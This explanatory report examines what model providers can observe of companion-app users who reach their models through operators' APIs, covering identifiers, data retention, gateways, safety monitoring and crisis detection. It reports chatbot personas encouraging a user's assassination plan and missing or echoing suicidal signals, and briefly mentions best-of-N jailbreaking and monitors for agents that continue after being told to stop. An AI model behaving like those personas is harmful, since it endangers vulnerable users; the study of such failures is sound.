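# What AI model providers can see of the people who use companion apps built on their models

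## What does a model provider see when someone talks to a companion app?

A companion app has a chatbot that keeps up a personal relationship with its user. The chatbot has a name and a character, refers to earlier conversations, and plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the US consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a count by the analytics firm Appfigures of at least 337 companion apps earning revenue worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025. Some of the firms behind them are tiny. Nomi reported to eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, that it had a staff of seven and did no initial training of language models. It was one of four companion services that answered the regulator's questions for *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026.

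A firm of that size can still offer a fluent companion by building on a model that another company trained. Often that means sending its users' conversations to the other company, so each exchange involves three parties. The end user talks to the companion and usually has an account only with the app. The operator builds the app, runs its servers and deals with the end user. The model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model and sells the operator access to it. The provider's model generates the sentences that a lonely or suicidal person reads, but the provider has no direct dealings with that person. What the provider could notice or do depends first on what the operator's server sends.

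There is little public evidence about companion apps that run on another company's model. It consists mostly of developer documentation, one provider's account of a customer, and operators' answers to a regulator. Public Citizen describes the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025, whose families sued over their conversations with Character.AI and ChatGPT, but both of those services deal with their users directly.

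### Why the operator resends the conversation

The operator's software reaches the model by sending API requests. An API is an interface that accepts text from another company's server and returns a reply. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Its parameters stay fixed while it is in service, and it computes each reply from the text in the request, so it can continue a conversation only if it receives the earlier messages again.

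Providers mostly leave keeping the conversation history to the operator. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as "stateless" and tells developers to send the full conversational history with each request. OpenAI likewise tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". Google's *Manage application history* tells them to store the exchange in their own application and select the relevant part for each call.

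Resending the whole history with every message soon becomes expensive, because providers charge by the amount of text. At the two-hundredth message, the operator pays to send 199 old messages along with the new one. Every model also has a context window, which limits how much text a single request can hold. Because its conversations are meant to go on for months, a companion app runs into both problems sooner than most software does, and its operator has good commercial reasons to send a shortened history.

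Some provider features are exceptions to statelessness. OpenAI's Conversations API stores an exchange under a durable identifier, which an operator can reuse across sessions and devices. Anthropic is testing message threads, where the operator sends only the new messages and Anthropic keeps the rest until the thread expires, five minutes after its last request. Anthropic also offers a trial feature called compaction, which can summarise older turns on its own system and keep the latest ones word for word. With these features, a provider handles more of the conversation than a single shortened request would contain, but they are optional, and an operator can manage its own history instead.

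### The parts of a request

The fullest public description of a companion app's requests is a promotional customer story, OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026). Tolan is a voice app with an animated character and more than 200,000 monthly users, run by the startup Portola. It builds the model's context from scratch at every turn, combining a summary of the chat, the most recent messages, a persona card, memories retrieved from a database, guidance on tone and live signals from the app. OpenAI does not specify what those signals are.

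Other apps will differ in detail, but the main components are probably similar. A request normally opens with the system prompt, standing instructions that the end user does not see. In a companion app, the operator writes this prompt to set out the persona: the character's name, history, manner of speaking and limits. At Tolan, an in-house science fiction writer drafts the characters and a behavioural researcher refines them. Users may contribute too. Nomi lets them set a companion's backstory, appearance, preferences and boundaries, so what the model receives as the operator's instructions can include the user's own wording.

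The memory summary is a short note on the user and past conversations. The operator also supplies this, usually through software. Tolan's system searches its store of memories at each turn, using the user's latest message and questions it generates, such as who the user is married to. A nightly job removes entries of little value (OpenAI's example is that the user drank coffee today) and resolves contradictions. The provider thus receives the facts that the operator's software selected as useful for the next reply, and this selection can omit a great deal that matters for the user's safety.

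The recent messages come next, and they are normally the only part that contains the user's own words at any length. The provider depends on the operator to copy those words faithfully. The companion's earlier lines are even less certain. Anthropic tells developers that previous assistant turns need not come from its model, Claude, and that they can insert synthetic ones. An app may do this for ordinary reasons, such as switching models mid-conversation. So a provider cannot treat the history in a request as a reliable record of what the user read on the screen.

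An operator can add optional metadata to a request, such as a safety identifier, a string that marks requests as coming from the same end user without naming that person. Anthropic requires an API key in the header of every request to authenticate the customer's account, and ties each key to a workspace within that account. The key identifies the operator, or an intermediary that forwards the operator's requests, and all of an app's users can share one key.

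A single message from a user may also trigger more than one request. Tolan uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert its memories into numbers that software can search by meaning, then stores the results in a database supplied by another company. Text about a user presumably passes through OpenAI's systems twice, first as conversation and then as an isolated fact for indexing. This gives the provider more text but doesn't make the person easier to track.

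### What stays on the operator's servers

The operator keeps whatever it does not choose to send to the model provider: the account, the payment record, session times, the full chat log and, depending on its practice, chats the user has deleted. eSafety's findings on Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI show some of what operators know. They cover July to September 2025 and rest on the companies' own answers, which the regulator did not test. For age checks, the services relied on app-store ratings, the age users declared at signup, or both. Character.AI notified users in its under-18 version after an hour on the service, so it measured their time. Over those three months it also received 642 user reports about self-harm that it confirmed as breaches of its terms, while Chai received 28 and Nomi two.

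Portola also measures behaviour. After Tolan moved to GPT-5.1, its next-day retention rose by more than 20 percent and failures to recall a memory fell by 30 percent, a figure Portola derived from signs of frustration in the app. A parallel system follows the emotional tone of each conversation and adjusts the character's delivery. OpenAI could publish the retention figure because its customer had it. A stream of separate requests doesn't directly show whether a particular person came back the next day.

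An operator's own safety system can also change what the provider receives. Chai told eSafety that when its classifiers (automated systems that label text by category) detect an intent to self-harm, a different model answers the message. Chai did not say whether that model comes from another supplier. If an app did send such messages to another supplier, the provider of its usual model might receive them only later, as part of the conversation history in another request, or not at all.

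### An invented example: day 90

The following case is invented and will come up again in later sections. A woman is on her 90th day with a companion. She has gone from writing 40 messages a day in the first days to 160 now. On day 41 she told the companion that she was having suicidal thoughts. Each request the operator sends to the model provider's stateless API contains the persona, a 150-word memory summary and the last 20 messages, ten hers and ten the companion's.

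| | What the operator holds | What reaches the provider in a request on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account, email address, declared age, payment record | The operator's API key; perhaps a hashed identifier for the user |
| Time with the companion | 90 days, with the start and end of every session | Nothing, unless the summary includes it |
| Volume of messages | The daily count, and its rise from 40 to 160 | Her last ten messages |
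| Disclosure on day 41 | The full exchange and any alert from the app's own classifier | Nothing, unless the summary includes it |
| Conversation on day 90 | All of it | The last 20 messages |
| Deleted chats | Possibly still in storage | Nothing, unless a trace survives in the summary |
| Persona | The current text and earlier versions | The current text |

If her use rose steadily, she has written about 9,000 messages in total. The request contains ten of them, which is a sixteenth of what she now writes in a day.

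The provider did receive the disclosure on day 41, when her words arrived as the newest message in a request. They stayed in the 20-message history for the next nine requests, then dropped out. A provider that checked requests as they came in had ten chances to recognise a crisis signal, meaning evidence of acute risk. On day 90 it can recover the disclosure only from the memory summary, or from stored requests that it can still connect to her.

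The growth in her use might be a dependence signal (evidence that she relies on the companion in a way that harms or displaces the rest of her life), or she might just enjoy the app and have a free month. Either way, the growth is harder to find, because no single request shows the change from 40 to 160. The provider processes at least 160 requests a day for her, mixed in with those of the operator's other users, and it can count them as hers only if something links them.

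### Which apps use an outside provider's model

All of this assumes that the operator sends the conversation to another company. Some companies offer companions that run on their own models. Public Citizen's examples include Meta, which has companions on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, which has animated characters in its Grok chatbot. In these cases the operator is also the model provider and can in principle combine the account, the history and the model's traffic. Other operators take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run it on servers they own or rent. The model's developer receives none of these conversations, so its monitoring could not detect a user in distress.

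Which arrangement a given app uses is hard to learn from outside. eSafety asked its four services for the name, version and type of every model in production, and published only the types. Its figures are shares of the number of models at each service, rounded:

| Service | Proprietary | Commercial, unmodified | Commercial, fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | – | 52% | 15% |
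| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | – |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | – | 17% |
| Chub AI | – | – | – | 100% |

A fine-tuned model has been trained further for a particular purpose; community versions come from members of open platforms who share them publicly. The percentages in the two commercial columns are shares of models, not messages, so they don't show how much conversation goes to outside providers. A single model could carry nearly all of a service's chat, and some of the models counted do other work, such as producing speech or screening content. "Commercial" also describes only who released a model, so the operator may call it through an API or run a copy itself.

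An outside company may handle users' text even when an app's model is proprietary. Chai told eSafety that an external partner hosted one of its proprietary models and implemented safety mechanisms. The partner checked the model's inputs but not its outputs. It was therefore processing and screening the text of some Chai conversations, which is close to the position of a model provider. eSafety does not name the partner.

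Tolan is therefore unusual among current apps because its supplier is publicly named and there is a published account of its requests. By most accounts, Replika, one of the older companion apps, ran part of its chat on OpenAI's GPT-3 in the early 2020s, but that doesn't show where its users' messages go now.

### What providers publish about their customers' apps

Providers could narrow this gap, since the API key links each request to an account, but they publish little of this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their public disclosures and found an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Use and impact after release were among the most opaque subjects, alongside training data and computing power. The index does not single out companion apps, but an outsider would need the missing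 information about use to list the companion apps built on a given model.

Besides occasional customer lists, Anthropic published an analysis in September 2025 of a large part of its API traffic, sorted by the tasks businesses and developers used it for, prominently coding. A later edition (Anthropic, 2026) classifies use as work, personal or coursework and reports that personal use has a lower baseline on the API than in the company's chat products. A companion app's traffic would presumably count as personal use, along with requests for recipes and holiday plans. The figures cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, which excludes apps that reach Claude through another company's cloud.

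The same 2026 report shows how much more a provider can learn about users of its own products. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage, sampling up to 20 sessions per person across its chat, desktop and coding products. It did not extend that link to people who use Claude through someone else's app. Anthropic also left out all data from API customers when it ran a pilot that gave outside research teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR insights from roughly 250,000 conversations each.

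## Can the provider recognise the same user across requests?

The woman in the example generates 160 or more requests on day 90. To recognise that they come from one person, the provider needs an identifier that stays the same across requests and a record of earlier requests to compare with the new one. The identifier alone would let it count her messages but not reread them. Without an identifier, it would have to match thousands of overlapping fragments of text by their wording. The operator has a lot of influence over whether the provider gets the identifier or the text.

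The providers' documentation and announcements describe what their systems accept and store, but no one seems to have published measurements from companion apps' API traffic, not even the share of operators that send a user identifier.

### The identifier field

OpenAI and Anthropic each provide an optional field for identifying the user, called `safety_identifier` at OpenAI and `metadata.user_id` at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that any product where individuals interact with a model, which includes companion apps, send a string unique to each user, made by hashing the username or email address. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says that sending an ID lets Anthropic pinpoint violations of its rules more precisely, and it asks operators to hash whatever they send.

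A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and recovering an unknown input from the output is impractical. The operator can therefore hash the woman's email address on day 1 and again on day 90, and send the provider the same string both times. This lets the provider link the two requests without learning her address or identity.

However, anyone who knows or guesses a user's email address can hash it and look for a match. This weakness is relevant to the legal status of hashed identifiers. An operator can prevent such matching by adding a secret value to the address before hashing it, or by sending a random account number instead.

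Hashing her address also protects her less than it might appear to, because the provider can often learn more about who she is from the memory summary in the same request than from the identifier. A companion's memory needs personal details to be useful, so the summary may well include her first name, her job and the date of her sister's wedding.

Operators have a practical reason to send user identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if one user's activity looks suspicious, the whole organisation can lose access to a model when the operator sends no identifiers, but OpenAI may cut off only that user when it does. These rules concern hacking, so an operator whose users are lonely or suicidal rather than malicious seems to run little risk by leaving the identifier field empty.

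### Sessions, voice calls and new accounts

OpenAI suggests sending a session ID instead of a hashed account name for people who try a product without signing in. If the app issues a new session ID at each visit, someone who comes back every evening for 90 days looks like 90 people. This probably matters more for free trials than for long relationships, because an app that stores memories of its users needs some kind of account to attach the memories to. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also advise operators to make people sign up.

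Even when a user is signed in, the provider may not be able to link all of their requests. OpenAI tells developers that safety identifiers do not carry over between APIs or sessions, so the operator has to attach the same value every time. Suppose the woman types to her companion during the day and talks to it aloud at night. The app might send the text through OpenAI's Responses API and the speech through its Realtime API, which takes the identifier in a separate header when the session opens. If the developers included the identifier for text but overlooked it for speech, her late-night calls, which may be the conversations that matter most, would reach OpenAI without it.

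An identifier is tied to an account, which doesn't always correspond to one person. If someone deletes their account and opens another, the provider sees a new user with no history. If two people share a login, the provider sees one user whose circumstances keep changing.

### What a gateway does to the identifier

Some operators send requests to the model provider through a gateway, such as Vercel's AI Gateway or OpenRouter, which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever company's model the operator has chosen. The provider then receives the user identifier only if the gateway passes it on.

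According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the operator supplies one identifier and Vercel writes it into the field that the receiving provider uses, which is `safety_identifier` for OpenAI and Meta and `metadata.user_id` for Anthropic. Vercel does this even when the operator reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. If the first model is unavailable and the gateway falls back to another, it sends the same identifier with the request.

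This is convenient for the operator, but it can split one person's history across several providers. Suppose Claude is unavailable for an hour on day 41, and in that hour the woman discloses her suicidal thoughts and then writes a dozen more messages. The gateway sends them all to an OpenAI model. OpenAI has one alarming exchange from an identifier it has never seen. Anthropic has the rest of the 90 days, and by the time her requests return to Claude, the disclosure has dropped out of the 20-message history. Both companies hold the same identifier for her, but they would have to compare records to find that out.

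Small technical differences can also make one user look like two. Vercel's gateway limits user identifiers to 64 characters, and its Chat Completions interface truncates longer ones. OpenAI's limit, given for image requests, is 128. A SHA-256 hash in the usual notation is exactly 64 characters long, so it passes through unchanged. But if an operator uses longer identifiers and sends some requests directly to OpenAI and others through the gateway, OpenAI could receive two identifiers for each user. The same would happen if a gateway hashed identifiers again with its own secret to protect privacy and the operator changed its route.

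Some requests don't carry the identifier. OpenAI's Embeddings API, the kind of service Tolan uses to index its memories, has no `safety_identifier` field. Vercel forwards an older field called `user` on those requests, but only to OpenAI, so other companies' embedding models receive the text of the memory without a user identifier.

### Why one person on two apps looks like two people

Suppose the woman uses two companion apps built on the same provider's model and writes 80 messages a day in each. The first app hashes her internal account number, and the second hashes her email address. The provider receives two unrelated strings from two customers and cannot tell from them that the two moderately heavy users are one person who spends most of the day talking to companions.

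The strings would match only if both apps hashed the same email address in the same way and added no secret value. OpenAI's guidance allows either an email address or an internal ID, so this could happen by accident, but no provider could rely on it for a safety system. If she also has a ChatGPT account, neither app's identifier connects to it.

Keeping a person's accounts in different apps unlinked protects her privacy. A provider that could link them would hold a record of her intimate life across services she had deliberately kept apart, and she might not know the provider was involved. But without that link, the provider can only count her use of one account in one app, so a low count is weak evidence of how much time she spends with companions overall.

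### How long the text stays

A provider can use an identifier to link requests only while it still has data from the earlier ones. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, replies and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs to do so to protect its services or a third party from harm. The third-party exception might cover an end user in danger, although OpenAI does not mention that case.

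Thirty days is short for a companion relationship. The disclosure on day 41 is gone from the logs by day 71. On day 90, the logs go back only to about day 60. If her use rose steadily, she was already writing about 120 messages a day by then. OpenAI could find about 4,200 of her messages and see that she went from 120 to 160 a day, but it couldn't see the fourfold increase since her first days.

Retention depends on which tool the operator uses. OpenAI stores exchanges in its Conversations API until the operator deletes them, so an app built on that feature could leave all 90 days of a user's conversations on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI keeps nothing from its transcription service or from the free Moderation API, which screens text for harmful content. If an operator ran every message through the Moderation API and one was flagged on day 41, OpenAI would have no log of the check.

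Operators can also ask OpenAI to keep less, and OpenAI can in some cases insist on keeping more:

| Arrangement at OpenAI | What happens to prompts and replies |
|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI logs them for up to 30 days |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI leaves them out of its abuse logs; features that store conversations still work |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | OpenAI leaves them out of its abuse logs and switches off storage of replies in its main text APIs |
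| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them, and OpenAI's automated systems check them |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI stores them encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep, and its staff may read, what its classifiers flag |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR need OpenAI's approval, and customers who get it take on responsibility for their users' conduct and for any legal duties to moderate and report. A small companion operator that has never applied for either is presumably on the default. OpenAI can impose either of the last two arrangements on approved customers for particular models, with written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity", which may or may not cover a companion app where users keep talking about suicide.

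ZDR does not remove every link between requests. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules allow it to limit access for a single safety identifier after suspicious activity passes a threshold, including for ZDR customers. This implies that OpenAI keeps some running tally for each identifier, even though it has discarded the text. A similar tally could in principle count self-harm flags or requests per day without storing any of the woman's text.

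### Joining requests by their wording

Where the provider stores text, it could link many requests even if the operator sent no identifier. In the example, each request holds the last 20 messages. The next request drops the two oldest and adds the companion's reply and her new message, so the two requests share 18 identical messages. A fairly simple program could use this overlap to link them. If the operator carries the 20 messages over from one night to the next morning, the program could also link those two sessions. If the operator starts each session with an empty history, the provider can link sessions only by the persona and the memory summary, both of which change.

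Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes tracking end users in this way in its developer guidance. A serious objection to doing so is that it would recreate, without anyone's agreement, the individual record that an operator may have chosen not to provide.

Providers already match repeated text to save computing time. With prompt caching, OpenAI keeps the intermediate numbers its model computed from a prompt and reuses them when a later request opens with the same text. It may hold them, encrypted, on the machine that did the work for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The cache does not identify the user, but it suggests that recognising an overlap between two requests would be easier than deciding whether a provider should do it for thousands of strangers.

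### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the reaction to it

In 2026 the two companies disagreed about whether they could protect their most capable models without storing customers' text. From 9 June, Anthropic required prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, even for organisations that had previously used Claude with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic also gave state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. Its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system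 flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" with a real risk to the business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic changed course on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released new enterprise safeguards alongside Claude Fable 5.1 and presented them as equivalent to ZDR. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to enterprises that had found it hard to use the models with sensitive information.

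"Drops" overstates the change, because customers under the new system must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. They gain control over where that data is stored. A 30-day minimum retention period also remains the default for all six models that Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for a limited time for "their own internal business applications", which doesn't describe a companion app open to the public. An operator that ran such an app on Fable 5.2 today would normally come under the 30-day rule, and Anthropic would keep a month of its users' conversations.

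Few operators are likely to do so, given the price. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. If each of the woman's requests were 1,500 tokens long and each reply 100, her 160 messages would cost the operator about $3.20 a day, or $96 a month, before any discount for repeated text. That is probably far more than she pays for the app. Most companion apps presumably run on cheaper models, which Anthropic's rule doesn't cover.

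### Checking text that the provider does not keep

With Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer can keep the record of its activity in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do, and that no Anthropic employee needs to review anything. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that this gives the same privacy as ZDR. EFS does keep the text away from Anthropic's staff, but under ordinary ZDR there would be no stored window for an automated system to read.

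OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for ZDR customers judged each interaction alone. PSP extends the checks across related interactions. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide on enforcement, but its staff do not see the conversation unless the customer shares it. The announcement does not explain how the system decides which interactions are related, so it's unclear how much this depends on the operator sending an identifier.

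OpenAI promised a rollout and a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation now lists ZDR with PSP among the retention options and cites an appendix of the white paper, so both appear to have been released. The Russian technology site iXBT reported on 28 November, in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), that the PSP rollout had begun in September and that Anthropic had opened a beta of EFS to corporate customers.

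A companion app's operator may qualify for PSP, which Axios reported is for eligible enterprise and API customers, not for people on consumer ChatGPT plans. An operator that serves consumers through the API is still an API customer. It would need OpenAI's approval, its own storage and the staff to meet the technical requirements, which is a lot to ask of a company with seven employees. Anthropic refers to "eligible" customers for EFS but doesn't say whether a consumer app can be one. It designed the system with more than 100 organisations in fields such as banking, healthcare and law, and many of their concerns were about regulated business data.

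For companion users, the threats these systems look for matter more than eligibility. EFS looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials, among other serious misuse. OpenAI says PSP is aimed at people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research, and at AI agents that carry on after someone tells them to stop. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither company mentioned suicide, self-harm or emotional dependence when announcing these systems.

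Yet their main argument applies to dependence almost unchanged. Both companies hold that some risks become visible only when a system looks at many interactions together, and a person's gradual withdrawal into a companion is one of them. A provider could in principle use the same machinery to detect it, if it defined the pattern and trained a classifier to find it, though a 30-day window would still be short. A bank wants to know that someone has stolen its credentials, but a companion operator that receives a flag about a user's 160 messages a day already knew the number and may welcome such heavy use.

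OpenAI is working on a tool that would let it see even less. In late November it began a closed test of Private Inference, which runs the model inside an isolated hardware environment to protect prompts and replies during processing. According to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test, invited selected customers, and presented PSP as the automated safety review to accompany it. If such arrangements spread from businesses to consumer apps, providers may receive only automated signals.

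### Why the operator's choice of API matters

OpenAI already has one system that can recognise a later request as part of an earlier conversation, but its coverage depends on how the operator built its software. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that misread their instructions in consequential situations, such as when they transfer sensitive data or delete something.

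OpenAI's monitoring is most complete when operators use the Responses API and let OpenAI preserve some of the context. They can do this by keeping the model's earlier reasoning for the next call, holding a connection open or having OpenAI compress older turns. OpenAI can then identify continuations of a conversation and block them. Without any of these features, OpenAI still monitors Responses API requests and can send alerts, but it does not automatically stop the conversation. The system does not cover requests through the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks still apply to them.

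A companion app that rebuilds its context from its own database at every turn, like the one in the example, has little need for the features that give the fullest coverage, so it would fall into the second or third group. Its developers would probably have chosen this design for cost and control, without considering how it would affect what the provider can see. Two apps could send OpenAI identical words from equally distressed people, and OpenAI could follow the conversation in only one of them.

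Even at its fullest coverage, the monitoring links the parts of a single conversation, not a person's separate conversations. If the woman starts a new chat on day 91, a system that recognises continuations cannot link it to her earlier ones. The monitoring also has no welfare purpose currently, but it shows that OpenAI can follow an exchange through the API when it has a reason to, provided the operator has left it enough of the context.

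### Children under 13

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells developers not to process personal data of children under 13, or under the applicable age of digital consent, without first implementing zero data retention (ZDR). In the European Union, that age varies by country between 13 and 16. The rule keeps OpenAI from storing these children's conversations for a month, but it also leaves OpenAI with no earlier text to consult if a child's messages become worrying.

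The operator is responsible for noticing such a turn. OpenAI requires organisations that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate, and suggests monitoring and reporting mechanisms with escalation paths for high-risk interactions. It reserves the right to audit these organisations and can suspend those that repeatedly fail to comply. But an audit under ZDR would have to rely on the operator's records, since OpenAI would have no copies of the conversations to check them against.

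How well the rule works depends on how well the operator knows its users' ages. OpenAI lets customers set retention separately for each project, so an app could route children's conversations through a ZDR project and leave adults on the default. But the services that answered eSafety had little more than declared ages and app-store ratings to identify children. A child who claims to be 18 would then stay in the provider's 30-day logs as an adult, even though a child who gives her real age might get ZDR.

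PSP could ease this conflict because it allows automated checks across a ZDR customer's interactions while the operator keeps the text. OpenAI would have to extend those checks to the risks children face on companion apps, and the operator would have to qualify.

### What the provider can link in each case

The table below shows how identifiers and storage combine for the woman on day 90. The middle column assumes that the provider uses systems such as PSP or EFS to look for signs of distress, which neither company has announced doing.

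| | Provider stores the text for 30 days | Operator stores the text and the provider's systems check it | Nobody stores the text for the provider (ZDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable identifier** | All her requests since about day 60, with their text and daily number; the disclosure on day 41 is gone | Her requests within the stored window, seen only by automated systems; OpenAI would learn a category and severity, while Anthropic's flags would go to the operator | No earlier text; possibly a tally of her requests and of past flags |
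| **No identifier** | Requests whose histories overlap, if the provider matches their wording; a new session with an empty history may break the chain | The same overlaps, if the system looks for them; otherwise only patterns across the whole app | Nothing beyond the current request, except which customer's key sent it |

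## Which signs of crisis show in a single request?

A provider that stores nothing and receives no identifier still processes the text of the current request, which is sometimes enough to recognise an emergency. If the woman in the example writes that she is going to end her life tonight, the provider does not need the previous 89 days to see that she is in danger. If she writes "thank you for everything, sleep well", the provider would have to know much more about her to tell whether she is in crisis.

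A provider can see a little of the user's earlier conversation only if it checks the whole request, including the recent history and the memory summary, and not just the newest message.

Most of the published evidence on detecting crises comes from ChatGPT, Claude.ai, a mental-health app and simulated conversations. The data most similar to a companion app's API traffic is a week of conversations on a research platform that used an OpenAI model.

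### Crisis signals by the context they need

| Signal | Invented example | What one request can reveal | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement of intent | "I'm going to end my life tonight" | The intent, from the newest message alone | Whether she is speaking for herself or for a character |
| Request for means | A question about the danger of a medicine | The subject | Why she is asking |
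| Indirect hint | "They'd all manage better without me" | Low mood | Whether this is a bad evening or a long decline |
| Farewell | "Thank you for everything, sleep well" | Usually nothing unusual | Whether she is going to bed or saying goodbye for good |
| Delusion built up over weeks | "The signals were stronger today" | A strange belief, if she states it outright | How it grew, and whether the companion encouraged it |

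*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes assessments in which chatbots did well on single, explicit crisis messages and badly when the signs emerged gradually. In one of these, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, working with Stanford psychiatrists, found that leading chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", warning signs scattered across a conversation.

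An explicit statement helps only if a person or system acts on it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists the case of a 13-year-old who told a Character.AI persona called Hero about her suicidal thoughts. The persona replied sympathetically but did not direct her to crisis services, and she died in November 2023. A classifier could probably have flagged what she wrote.

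A question about suicide methods is harder to interpret, because a novelist, a worried parent and someone planning suicide can all ask it. People in danger may also disguise their reasons. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was having suicidal thoughts when he told a chatbot that he was not suicidal and was a student doing research. It might be possible to detect such a cover story from the surrounding messages, but not from the question alone.

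Indirect hints are ambiguous even to specialists. One psychological theory holds that people come to desire suicide when they feel both that they are a burden and that they do not belong, but many people who are in no danger express one of these feelings on a bad day. When six experts reviewed definitions of five levels of suicide risk, only four accepted the definition of "early signs", while at least five accepted each of the others.

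Some hints of a crisis make sense only to a reader who has seen an earlier message. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot's own model recognised the code and offered crisis resources. If a companion app sent only the last 20 messages and the explanation came before them, the provider would receive the code without the explanation.

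A farewell can look ordinary. In his final exchange with a Character.AI persona before his death, Sewell Setzer III received a message encouraging him to "come home", a line that would also be unremarkable between two characters in a love story.

Delusions can be obvious or almost invisible in one request. OpenAI has published a sample conversation in which the user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts, and that message alone is alarming. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* lists the case of a man who believed that his chatbot, Sarai, was an angel. He called himself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*, and Sarai encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. A reader could easily mistake twenty messages from that relationship for fan fiction.

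Past behaviour, particularly earlier attempts and self-harm, is the strongest predictor of suicide, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, but it is usually missing from the request. Even clinicians who know this history predict poorly. Their primer quotes Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. A provider can use a classifier to recognise signs of distress in text, but not to predict who will attempt suicide.

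### How a self-harm classifier scores a message

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for text and images through its Moderation API. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The score measures the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so someone whose message scores 0.9 for self-harm isn't necessarily in more danger than someone whose message scores 0.6. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and about 0.001 for self-harm.

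Three of the categories concern self-harm, which OpenAI defines to include suicide, cutting and eating disorders:

- `self-harm` covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts such acts.
- `self-harm/intent` covers a speaker who expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to.
- `self-harm/instructions` covers encouragement to do it, or advice on how.

An explicit statement of intent fits the second category well. A request for means of self-harm fits the third less well, because that category describes the answer better than the question. A vague farewell fits none of them, and there is no category for delusions. The definitions sort content by subject, so `self-harm` can include a passage from a tragic novel as well as a diary entry.

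An operator can ask for these scores in the same request that generates the companion's reply, and gets one set for the input and another for the output. OpenAI advises using the scores as signals for the app's own policy, not to block content automatically. It warns that even a careful refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The classifier doesn't process audio, so the woman's late-night calls would need to be transcribed first.

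These scores go to operators who ask for them. OpenAI evidently also runs classifiers for its own abuse monitoring, but it does not appear to have published whether those are designed to detect suicidal users, or how well they do so.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier for its own chat product, Claude.ai. This small AI model checks active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, a banner with helpline details appears. Anthropic says in its published protocol that it uses this detection in its "consumer facing application". The protocol does not extend the system to apps that reach Claude through the API, and Anthropic could not put a banner in another company's app anyway.

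### What the accuracy figures cover

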